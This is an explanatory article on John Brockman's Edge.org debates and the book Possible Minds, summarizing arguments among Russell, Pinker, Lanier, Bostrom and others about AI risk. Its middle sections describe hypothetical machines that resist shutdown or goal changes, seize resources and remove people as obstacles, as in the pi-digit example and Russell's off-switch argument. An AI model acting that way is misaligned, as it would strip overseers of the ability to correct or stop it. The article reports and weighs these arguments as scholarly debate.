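# John Brockman's Possible Minds and the Edge.org debates on AI risk

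## Who is John Brockman, and how did Edge stage arguments about AI?

John Brockman is an American literary agent and editor whose clients are mostly scientists writing for the general public. He founded the Reality Club, a New York discussion group, and Edge.org, the online magazine that grew out of it. He also edited *Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI* (2019), a book of essays responding to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about machines from around 1950. From 2014 on, Edge published arguments among computer scientists, psychologists, physicists and philosophers over whether AI endangers humanity.

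Four terms recur in those arguments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across most domains, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Value alignment is the problem of making a machine pursue what people want, which may differ from the goal its designers specified. A person can accept some claims about these subjects and reject others. For example, someone may expect AGI within decades and still think value alignment is an ordinary engineering problem.

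### From cybernetics to the third culture

Brockman came to computers through the art world. In 1965 he was program manager of the Film-Makers' Cinematheque in New York, where he produced a festival of experimental film and performance. The composer John Cage invited him to a series of dinners and gave him a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) at one of them. Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of how animals, machines and societies steer themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does when it compares a room's temperature with a target and acts on the difference. Former colleagues of Wiener at Harvard and MIT read about the festival and asked Brockman to bring some of the artists to meet them. In an account published by Edge (2019), Brockman calls the two-day meeting "an informed failure", but he first saw a computer there, behind glass in a refrigerated room. He took a slogan from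 the period, "new technologies = new perceptions", meaning that people model themselves and their world partly on the machines they build.

Brockman set up his agency, Brockman, Inc., in 1973, according to a biography from the Bulgarian publisher Iztok-Zapad. The Reality Club met from 1981 to 1996 and then moved online as Edge, according to the magazine's own account, quoted in SourceWatch's *Edge*. Before the move, its members gathered in pubs, lofts, museums and living rooms.

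*The Third Culture* (1995), Brockman's best-known book, set out the rationale for Edge. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow had complained that two cultures, the literary and the scientific, no longer understood each other. Brockman's third culture consists of scientists and other empirical thinkers who write directly for the public, taking over the literary intellectual's role of telling people who they are. In the AI debates, this idea made skill at explaining things to outsiders as good a qualification as experience building AI systems. Edge asked geneticists, art historians and novelists about AI alongside the people who worked on it. This brought in objections seldom heard at technical conferences, but it also meant that much of the argument was about general principles, with few experiments to settle it.

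### The formats

Edge's motto is to seek out the most sophisticated minds, put them in a room and have them ask each other the questions they are asking themselves. The idea came from the artist James Lee Byars, who called his version the World Question Center. Brockman turned it into several formats, and each shaped the arguments differently.

In an Edge conversation, one person speaks or writes at length, and people whom Brockman has invited then reply in comments of up to 500 words, under the old name of the Reality Club. Edge's *Conversations* includes a 2020 example on a subject other than AI, in which a talk by the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant drew comments from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several physicists. According to the same page, Brockman also sought out an opponent for the physicist Freeman Dyson, who published an essay in 2007 predicting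 a new kind of biology. Brockman wondered why evolutionary biologists should care what a physicist thought, and wrote to Richard Dawkins to ask. The format is useful because critics answer a definite text. But it favors the first speaker, who sets the terms of the discussion and has far more room. A critic can make an objection in 500 words, but can hardly set out a rival theory. The 2014 conversation on AI took this form.

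Every year until 2018, Edge put an Annual Question to its contributors and published their short essays, typically more than a hundred of them according to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02018* (2018). The 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?" Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who answered it, says that contributors did not see one another's answers. They therefore couldn't follow the opinion of a famous contributor, so agreement between two essays carries a little more weight than it would in a discussion. But they also didn't have to answer objections, and one contributor could dismiss a worry that another defended a few pages later. The answers are also a poor guide to what experts as a whole believed, since Brockman chose whom to ask and they chose whether to reply.

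Edge also held seminars and "master classes", usually over a weekend, and later published the video and transcripts. The one most relevant to predictions about AI was a July 2015 course on forecasting, which the political scientist Philip Tetlock taught in five classes at a vineyard in Napa, California. According to Edge, his students included Kahneman, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research. Tetlock complained that pundits protect themselves by leaving out how likely an event is and when it should happen, so that nobody can prove them wrong. He proposed forecasting tournaments, in which people assign explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes occurring by a fixed date. Brooks and Hillis later took part in Edge's AI meetings, but Edge never ran its AI debates as a tournament, so most of the predictions in them are hard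 to score.

Edge had also held an annual dinner since 1999, sometimes called the "Billionaires' Dinner", where scientists ate with the founders of companies such as Amazon, Google and Facebook. Edge's guest list for one of these dinners includes Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, as well as Larry Page of Google and Paul Allen of Microsoft. The head of a company can speak more freely at a private dinner than on a stage, but critics cannot check what was said. The public record of most of these dinners consists of a guest list and some photographs.

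### The meetings that led to *Possible Minds*

The book began with a dinner of this kind, which Brockman gave in New York in January 2016 for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. That month, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go. Brockman wanted to hold another dinner in London with different guests. In an e-mail titled *Demis Hassibis* [sic], Brockman (2016) proposed a conversation among at most twelve people, to be filmed if Google allowed it. He wanted people who approached intelligence and learning from other directions, rather than scientists, and he named a musician, a novelist, two film directors, a curator and a playwright.

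The dinner took place that April. *Invitation* (Brockman, 2018), a letter announcing the book's launch, lists those present as Hassabis, the quantum physicist David Deutsch, the novelist Ian McEwan, the musician Brian Eno, the film director Terry Gilliam and the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist. Brockman said the purpose was to learn about self-improving, unsupervised machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data that no person has labeled.

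That same spring he took down his first edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which he had owned for years but never read. Wiener had written it for a general audience and worried in it about the runaway commercial use of the new technologies of control. Brockman thought this first edition described the present. According to Brockman, Wiener's peers pressed him to publish a milder edition in 1954, which left out the original closing chapter.

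In September 2016, Brockman gathered a group in Washington, Connecticut. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, suggested that the group rewrite Wiener's book together for the problems of seventy years later. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd agreed, saying an update from the field was due. Two more dinners followed, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that December and in London in March 2017. Meanwhile, Brockman asked others to read Wiener and discuss him with the group. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, an essay against the idea of a "singularity" after which machine intelligence outpaces us, the technologist Joi Ito credits one of these invitations with some of his thinking.

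Fifteen speakers met in Morris, Connecticut, on September 8 and 9, 2018, after the manuscript was finished and five months before the book was published. Edge released their talks during 2019 and wrongly dates the conference to that year on one of its pages, so readers may think it followed the book's publication. Brockman hoped the conference would be the pilot for a modern version of the Macy Conferences, the meetings of the 1940s and 1950s where cybernetics took shape.

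Edge thanks some fifty people for taking part in the events before the Morris conference. They include Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI could escape human control, as well as the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such fears are misplaced. Brockman brought in both camps, but he was not neutral. In his introduction to the book, he says it is time to challenge "the prevailing digital AI narrative", and he thought the power of the large technology companies had already borne out Wiener's warnings. By asking every author to start from Wiener rather than Bostrom, he tilted the discussion toward feedback, institutions and human misuse of machines.

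### Who chose the speakers, and who paid

Brockman chose the contributors and sent the invitations. By his account, he added newcomers to Edge's list when an established contributor such as Pinker, Eno or Dawkins recommended them, and he could not remember refusing such a request. Groups that grow by recommendation tend to add people who resemble their existing members. When BuzzFeed News looked at the site in September 2019, about 80 percent of its more than 900 listed contributors were men.

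Some of those contributors were also Brockman's clients. Pinker and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both wrote essays for *Possible Minds*, and LittleSis' *John Brockman* lists both, along with Dawkins, among the authors he represented. Scientific American also called Brockman Pinker's literary agent in January 2026. Brockman negotiated book deals for Kahneman, who sent a written comment to the Morris conference. In *This year's Edge question* (2018), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne mentions that he is a client and that Brockman put the Annual Question to "all of us" every year. BuzzFeed News describes the group as a mixture of authors Brockman represented and other prominent people in science and technology. Agents earn a share of their authors' income, so a platform that made his clients better known also helped his business. This is a reason to be careful about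 treating Edge's roster as representative of expert opinion, though it has no bearing on whether Pinker or Dennett argued well.

The Edge Foundation, the nonprofit behind the magazine, got part of its income from books. BuzzFeed News found about $1.48 million in income listed as "book contract" in the foundation's tax filings for 2001 to 2017. That was enough to cover the roughly $1.27 million Edge spent on its website, professional fees and other running costs, but not also the $706,000 it spent on travel, conferences and meetings.

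Donations made up the difference. Foundations associated with the financier Jeffrey Epstein gave about three quarters of them, $638,000 of almost $857,000 over those years. BuzzFeed News found no gifts from him between 2006 and 2008, when he was first investigated, was convicted of sex crimes and began his jail term. He then gave at least $50,000 a year from 2009 to 2011, and his last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015. He attended Edge events before and after the conviction, including a dinner and a master class in 2011. Edge held its last "Billionaires' Dinner" in March 2015, and in 2016 and 2017 together it took in $5,477, from a single donor. Brockman did not respond to BuzzFeed News's requests for comment. He invited Epstein to the London dinner in an e-mail of February 2016 and to the book's launch in a letter of December 2018. An unofficial mirror of the US Justice Department's Epstein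 files reproduces both documents, but neither shows that Epstein came or paid for anything.

After the book, Edge published talks and essays through 2020 and into 2021, including a piece by the physicist Frank Wilczek on May 18, 2021. The last episode of its podcast, with Kahneman, appeared on February 24, 2022, and the newest entry in Edge's listing is dated January 11, 2023. The site remains online, and according to a notice on Edge's *Ask a SciFoo Question?*, the Internet Archive will host it in perpetuity. Nearly all of the argument about AI among Edge's contributors therefore took place before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022.

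## What did Edge contributors argue about AI risk in 2014 and 2015?

In November 2014 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, visited Brockman in San Francisco and talked for an hour about warnings in the news from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Brockman published the talk on Edge and invited comments from the Reality Club. His introduction also mentioned Bostrom's recent book *Superintelligence*, and he told commenters they did not have to keep to Lanier's piece. Eighteen people replied, and several argued more about superintelligence than about Lanier's talk.

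### Lanier's case against "the myth of AI"

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to a story that people in the industry tell about AI, in which programmers are creating a new kind of being that will surpass humans and take over from them. He thought that people who welcome this prospect and people who dread it had accepted the same mistaken premise, and that the belief in AI was probably more dangerous than a real AI would be. He did not object to the techniques of AI. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on face recognition, and he loved that kind of research.

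Lanier compared the belief to a religion. Believers expect an end of days, which they call the singularity, and after it the rule of an all-powerful being. Lanier thought that historically, people had often given up power and labor to serve a god when they were really serving a priesthood. He saw the same arrangement in the digital economy, and his main example was automatic translation.

For three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate between two languages using their dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere did better by collecting a huge number of existing human translations and matching new text against them phrase by phrase. Slang and current events keep changing, so translation companies need fresh examples. Lanier said that they took these every day from millions of translators, who did not know and were not paid.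 Translators were also earning less during this time.

Lanier argued that the translation services could not run without translators, so he rejected the common comparison of such workers to the makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed once cars arrived. A company could present its service as a freestanding thinking machine only by ignoring the translators' contribution, which also left it with no one to pay. He also addressed the argument that translators get free online services in return, saying that this is an informal benefit, like the earnings of a musician who has to play every night. A person with a sick child needs savings or a steady job, which free translation does not provide.

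Lanier had a related complaint about programs that recommend films, books or romantic partners. Such a program learns from people's choices, but many of those people chose from what the program had already shown them. Unless its designers also observe people who have never seen its recommendations, nobody can tell how much the program measures tastes and how much it manipulates them. Lanier expected this to cause "a rise of nonsense" more than a rise of evil.

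These arguments concern who profits from AI and whether its users can trust it. Superintelligence could still be dangerous even if Lanier is right about both. The comparison with religion doesn't rule out the danger either, since a belief can resemble a religious one and be true. Lanier kept to the comparison in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), where he said that the argument over AI was "really about religion" and that one does not want to criticize other people's religions.

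Lanier argued that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. Suppose someone finds a way to 3-D print a cheap drone that can fly off and kill a person. Disaffected teenagers or terrorists might print large numbers of them, or an AI system might take over the printers and send out the same drones. Lanier thought the drones were the danger in either case, and that enough of them would be dangerous even if a random process controlled them. He concluded that society has to find some way to stop people from doing harm with such devices, and he thought that people in technology talked about rogue AI to avoid this uncomfortable political problem.

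This is a good argument for controlling drones, because the controls would help no matter who was directing the drones. But Lanier makes his scenarios equal by assuming the AI does exactly what the teenagers do. People who fear superintelligence expect it to do things teenagers couldn't, such as finding weapons nobody had thought to guard. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, objected on these grounds in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence.

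### Would a machine want to take over?

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, later cited the discussion as broadly representative of the arguments it had seen against worrying about AI, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. In the best known of these arguments, Pinker asked why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that being intelligent does not give anyone a particular goal. In his view, human tyrants want power because of how natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate. Machines do not share that history, so he thought that people who expect them to seize power project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

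Muehlhauser agreed with Pinker that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, an idea Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. But Muehlhauser denied that the fear of AI depended on machines with a lust for power. He argued that it depended on instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any final goal.

His example was a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. With more computers it could calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them. If someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, it will calculate fewer digits, so it has a reason to prevent that. People own most of the resources it could use, and they can also interfere with it or build a rival. A sufficiently powerful machine would therefore have a reason to get rid of people, even if it felt no hostility toward them. The same reasoning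 applies to many other goals.

This answers Pinker's point about motives but leaves much unproved. A machine too weak to defeat its owners would do better to cooperate with them. The argument also works best for a machine whose goal can never be fully met. A machine that has to calculate a thousand digits and then stop seems to have little use for a second data center. Muehlhauser knew of this objection and referred readers to Bostrom's replies in *Superintelligence*.

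Kevin Kelly, a writer at *Wired* magazine, had a more practical reason for staying calm. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, a version of his comment published on his website, The Technium, he argued that people would simply reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. Muehlhauser countered with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated programs nearly bankrupted it before anyone could react.

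Kelly also doubted that an AI would prevent its makers from changing it. Engineers would have little use for a program they could not alter, and he did not see what the AI would gain, since it might just as well decide to let anyone change it. The pi machine suggests a reason to resist, since it will calculate fewer digits if someone gives it another goal. Kelly's broader expectation that people will correct AI's faults as they appear is harder to dismiss, because they have done so with most other machines. It would fail if an AI did irreparable harm too quickly or if it resisted correction, which Knight Capital's programs, though fast, did not do.

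### How soon, and does it matter?

Other comments were about timing. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kelly asked AI researchers whether AI was improving exponentially. They could show him exponential growth in inputs such as processors and data, but nobody had a measure of intelligence that doubled at a regular rate. Kelly concluded that people would have decades to correct their machines.

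In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, Brooks, who had spent his career building robots, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He believed that the people who worried had overestimated how far recent progress on narrow tasks had brought researchers toward general intelligence. MIRI argued in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that part of the disagreement arose because most AI researchers had encountered the case for safety research secondhand, through headlines and tweets. That may explain why Brooks and MIRI talked past each other, but it does not show that his timetable was wrong.

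Muehlhauser said that MIRI's argument did not depend on exponential progress or on AGI coming soon. He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. He and Bostrom put more weight on later dates than the scientists did. They wanted safety work to begin early because they expected it to be extremely difficult and to need decades of preparation. A distant date for AGI was therefore not enough to show that the work could wait.

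### Russell on what an optimizer leaves out

Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), which appeared after most of the other comments, takes its title from a remark by the physicist Ernest Rutherford. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from the atom as "the merest moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Brooks had suggested that a breakthrough experts thought impossible might be centuries away, but Russell said that Szilard's came within hours.

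The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible. It is a weaker guide to timing, because Szilard did not demonstrate the fission reaction until March 1939, more than five years after he had the idea. We can also learn little about how often such surprises happen from a single example chosen for its surprise. Russell did not claim that the story proved anything about AI. He thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster was enough to justify concern, and he complained that many contributors had attacked unconvincing arguments, such as those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil.

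Russell's own argument was about machines that make good decisions, meaning decisions whose expected results score highly on a utility function. This function assigns a number to each outcome, and a human designer presumably writes it. The designer may leave out something that matters. Suppose a system can set *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. According to Russell, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be highly undesirable.

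For example, a factory might have 100 units of money to divide between output, *x*, and safety, *s*, so *x* + *s* = 100. The machine that runs the factory scores each plan by *x* alone. Every unit it spends on safety lowers the score by one, so the best plan is *x* = 100 and *s* = 0. Safety gets nothing only because the score leaves it out. A less capable machine might have stopped searching at *x* = 70 and left 30 units for safety, so in this case a better optimizer is worse for the workers.

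The designers could add a rule that *s* must be at least 20. The machine would then choose *x* = 80 and *s* = 20, the minimum the rule allows. The rule protects the workers only if 20 units are enough, and the designers would need a similar rule for everything else they care about but have not scored.

Russell wrote that this happens often, but not necessarily every time. Safety falls to zero in the example because it competes with output for the same money. If the color of the factory's walls has no effect on output, the machine has no reason to change it. A machine with influence over the whole world would face more of this competition, since much of what people value uses land, energy or materials that the machine could use for something else.

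Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He added that any sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help it succeed at its task. He wanted AI researchers to change their aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and to treat this as part of their ordinary work, as fusion researchers treat containment. He did not want governments to regulate basic research.

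### The 2015 Annual Question

Two months later, Edge published the answers to its question about machines that think. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) counts 186 responses and 131,500 words, or about 700 words each. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote only three sentences, saying that he did not expect such machines in the foreseeable future. Later Edge pages give the total as 192, and so does The Marginalian (2015) in its notice of the book version. That figure counts people, since Edge's list of contributors has 192 names, but nine of them wrote four essays jointly, which leaves 187 essays. The 187th was probably added after the original count, since Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* had earlier counted only 182.

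Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, repeated the alpha-male objection. He also considered a problem much like Russell's, in which a system is so good at one goal, such as obtaining energy, that it overrides another, such as human safety. He thought this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design safeguards. He expected progress to be slow enough for people to learn from each partial version, using the same common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters. Like Russell, he drew on the history of expert predictions, but he pointed out that experts have wrongly promised some inventions, such as nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities, as well as wrongly dismissing others. By this point Pinker and Russell disagreed less about whether a machine could pursue a badly chosen goal than about whether ordinary engineering would catch the mistake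 in time.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that for machines to improve themselves in a runaway "intelligence explosion", they would have to run experiments, discover structures that make reasoning easier, design new algorithms and hardware, and then give their creations the resources and autonomy to repeat the process. Only the last step seemed dangerous to him. He thought engineers could easily limit the resources, as they do when testing any new device, and he considered the idea of a devious machine talking its way past them science fiction. His proposal depends on people being willing to keep the limits in place, and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach gave a reason to doubt that they would be. Once generally intelligent machines become feasible, he argued, every large company and government will have to use them or risk being driven out by rivals that do.

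In his answer on Edge, Bostrom argued that superintelligence could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, depending mainly on how hard it is to control. Recent work suggested that control was harder than people had supposed, though he allowed that someone might still find an easy solution. He said that nobody had much information about when superintelligence would arrive, so people should spread their estimates over a wide range of dates. He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quicker than the step to human-level AI.

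Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, did not expect good values to come with intelligence. He cited the philosopher David Hume's 1739 observation that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is. Yudkowsky argued that two machines could have the same accurate beliefs about the world, even if one preferred a galaxy full of strange and mostly happy minds and the other preferred a galaxy of paperclips. Learning more facts would not change the second machine's preference, so someone has to build the right preference into the first sufficiently advanced AI.

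Russell blamed part of the problem on a habit in his own field. AI researchers, like economists, treat the utility function as given from outside, so if a machine makes excellent decisions while pursuing a bad objective, they blame the objective. Russell said nobody would accept that excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is true. He wanted machines to do the same, and he pointed out that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values long before anyone built a superintelligence.

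Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, also reasoned from what an intelligent machine would find useful, but he was more optimistic. He expected intelligent machines to seek freedom of action, and he considered destructive acts unintelligent because they are hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom. This argument holds for a machine that may need people later. But Muehlhauser's pi machine would see people as the main threat to its freedom, so seeking freedom of action does not by itself make a machine safe.

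The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about machines that are not intelligent enough. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the prospect of an AI takeover to an urban legend, plausible enough to repeat and pleasantly frightening. In a passage quoted in MindBlog's *The Singularity* (2015), he warned that such alarms distract people from the more pressing problem that they are about to hand control to artificial agents that cannot think. Each step, such as giving up long calculations by hand, makes sense when people take it, so nobody decides to give up control as a whole. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan had a similar concern. Programmers understand each step of their programs, but they often cannot explain the result of billions of steps, which makes it hard to know when a machine has moved on to problems it handles badly.

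Brooks thought people were confusing performance with competence. A program could now correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, which few researchers would have predicted five years before. But it lacked the extensive knowledge of babies and toys that a person giving the same label would have. Brooks compared inferring from such successes that machines would soon conquer humanity to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drive. He admitted that nobody knew how long the remaining research would take or whether the approach would reach a dead end. That uncertainty counts against confident predictions of AGI, but it also makes it hard to be sure that the danger is centuries away.

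John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, thought the foreseeable danger came from people. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argued that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Evolution produced capable minds by combining many specialized programs, so he expected no master algorithm for general intelligence. Like Pinker, he thought people were projecting the dominance struggles of primates onto machines, which in 2015 had at most trivial motives and could take few actions. He worried more about humans bent on dominance using ever better technology, including computers, to win their conflicts.

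But Tooby also wrote that it would be "insane" to turn machines into motivated agents able to act in the world, so his reassurance depends on people choosing not to build such agents. The founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were among those trying to build more general systems. They told Edge that human-level AI was not imminent and would take "a generation of talented researchers". They expected this to leave the field some time to deal with safety, which they had long thought deserved serious attention.

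## What does Possible Minds argue about the dangers of AI?

*Possible Minds* came out in February 2019. Several of its 25 authors, including Russell, Pinker, Dennett and Brooks, had already argued about AI on Edge, but this time they wrote full chapters. According to Morris, in *Daniel C. Dennett on using AI to create "an entirely new sort of entity"*, Brockman asked the contributors to respond to Wiener and pointed them to the parable in which blind men each touch a different part of an elephant, and to a Wallace Stevens poem that looks at a blackbird in thirteen ways. In the book's introduction, Brockman called AI "the Second Coming and the Apocalypse at the same time".

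### Wiener's warnings

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener applied cybernetics to society. Laws, customs, the press and other institutions carry information about what is going wrong, and in a healthy society that information changes what the government does. Much of the book attacks communism, fascism, McCarthyism and authoritarian religion, which impose control from above.

Wiener worried that a machine able to learn could make decisions its makers would never have made. He compared it to a genie, which has no obligation to choose as people would. He also worried that people would use machines to rule other people. In the 1950 edition he warned of a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. In his chapter of *Possible Minds*, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker quotes both warnings, along with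 Wiener's remark that the danger comes "from what man makes of" the machine.

Wiener stated the problem of the djinnee more exactly in a 1960 article in *Science*. He argued that if people start a machine that acts so quickly or irrevocably that they cannot step in before it finishes, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Speed matters because a badly chosen purpose does less harm in a machine that people can stop and correct. Russell's chapter, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", takes its title from this passage.

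Some contributors thought Wiener had made mistakes. Seth Lloyd, an MIT physicist, argued that cybernetics went wrong where Wiener extended it to human beings. David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, found many of the arguments in Wiener's book closer to the nineteenth century than the twenty-first. He thought Wiener had never fully accepted the mathematician Claude Shannon's definition of information, which ignores meaning. In Shannon's theory, a message that picks one of two equally likely possibilities carries one bit, whether it reports a coin toss or the outcome of a war. These criticisms weaken Wiener's theory of society more than his 1960 warning, which depends only on a capable machine and people who misstate what they want.

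### Russell's case for an uncertain machine

Russell thought that AI researchers had been building the kind of machine Wiener warned about. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he applied his earlier point about self-preservation to the common reply that people could always switch such a machine off. He argued that a superintelligent machine would anticipate the attempt and prevent it, and he compared hoping to switch it off to hoping to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

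Russell wanted machines to try to satisfy people's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that this would make them more deferential to humans. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a machine that looks after a company's computers is deciding whether to delete a batch of old files. Deleting them is worth +10 to the owner if nobody needs them and −20 if somebody does. The machine assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

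If the machine deletes the files without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the deletion and let the owner switch it off. An owner who knows whether anyone needs the files will allow a good deletion and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The machine does best by leaving the owner in control of the switch, because the owner has information it lacks.

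Real owners make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is still better than switching off unless the owner is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time. A more confident machine has less to gain from asking. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, acting alone is worth +7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it should ignore an owner who is wrong more than about 18 percent of the time. Russell's proposal therefore depends on keeping the machine uncertain about the right things, because a machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even if it is certain only because its designers left the true possibility out of its calculations.

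Russell raised another difficulty in a conversation with Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020). People's preferences change, and a machine could change them to make them easier to satisfy. Anything the machine does will affect what people want to some extent, so its designers would have to decide which changes are acceptable. Russell said nobody knew how to do that.

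### Runaway AI and obedient AI

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped develop Skype, made the book's most alarming prediction, that continued progress in AI could start "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". The usual mechanism for such a process is the intelligence explosion that Dietterich had described on Edge in 2015. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn said that humans were the least intelligent species that could build superintelligence. If so, machines may be able to far surpass human ability, but it does not follow that they would do so quickly. Tallinn discussed a possible remedy in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019).

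Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, was also wary of a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted. It would have no scruples of its own, so it would carry out a cruel plan as efficiently as a kind one. Solving Russell's problem could therefore make a tyrant more powerful, unless people also decided whose wishes the machine should serve. Tegmark had complained in a 2017 essay that nearly all popular visions of the future were dystopian. He compared humanity to a person who expects to end up "perhaps in a cancer ward, or in jail" and makes no plans for anything better.

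### Pinker's case against alarm

Pinker found a conflict in Wiener's book. If an open society corrects itself through feedback, as Wiener argued, it should also be able to correct its use of machines. Pinker thought that prophets of technological disaster, including Wiener at times, ignored the power of laws, norms and institutions.

Pinker's main example was surveillance. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker and his fellow graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because he thought its only use would be government spying. Pinker argued that technology explains almost none of the variation in freedom of thought. States burned heretics when people wrote with quills, and in the age of the wireless Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for pacifism. Twenty-first-century democracies had the technology to put a camera in every bedroom but had not done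 so.

This is good evidence that advanced technology does not produce repression by itself. It is weaker evidence about what a repressive government could do with better tools, a case Pinker mentioned but treated as hypothetical. Rich democracies also differ from poor dictatorships in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of technology.

Pinker also rejected the idea that intelligence is a single power a machine could have in unlimited amounts. He called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge about a particular kind of problem. He argued that a machine would have to gain that knowledge by testing explanations against the world, and that experiments take time however fast its processors are. Even then, it would need people's help to build its chips and robots. His advice on a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer was not to build one.

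Pinker thought that stories about badly specified goals were self-refuting. In one, an AI that controls the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it not to drown people. Pinker argued that such a story assumes engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can outwit humanity but misunderstands a simple request. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means. To support his earlier view that ordinary engineering would catch such faults, he noted that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95 percent since their highs in the early twentieth century.

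### Russell's answers

Russell did not think the machine in these stories had misunderstood anything. It might know that its plan would harm people, but it would not change the plan if its designers had left that harm out of its objective. He thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine behaves as we would wish. Their disagreement on this point is partly about what the word means, but someone who adopts Pinker's definition still has to explain how engineers will build a machine that meets it.

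Pinker objected in 2020 that even ordinary machines serve several goals. A car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell replied that several goals, once combined, amount to a single ranking of possible futures, and the ranking can still omit something important. His example was the color of the sky. Nobody would list it as a human value, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. The machine might set whatever the list omitted to an extreme value, as Russell had argued in 2014 about variables missing from an objective.

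Russell also doubted that testing would catch these omissions. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications, he said, and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. To test a superintelligent machine properly, engineers would have to simulate all the ways it could use the world to reach its goal. Pinker answered that the same complexity would make superintelligence hard to achieve, since the machine could not predict people's reactions either. His answer is a reason to doubt stories in which a machine's plans work flawlessly, but a machine can do great harm without predicting everything.

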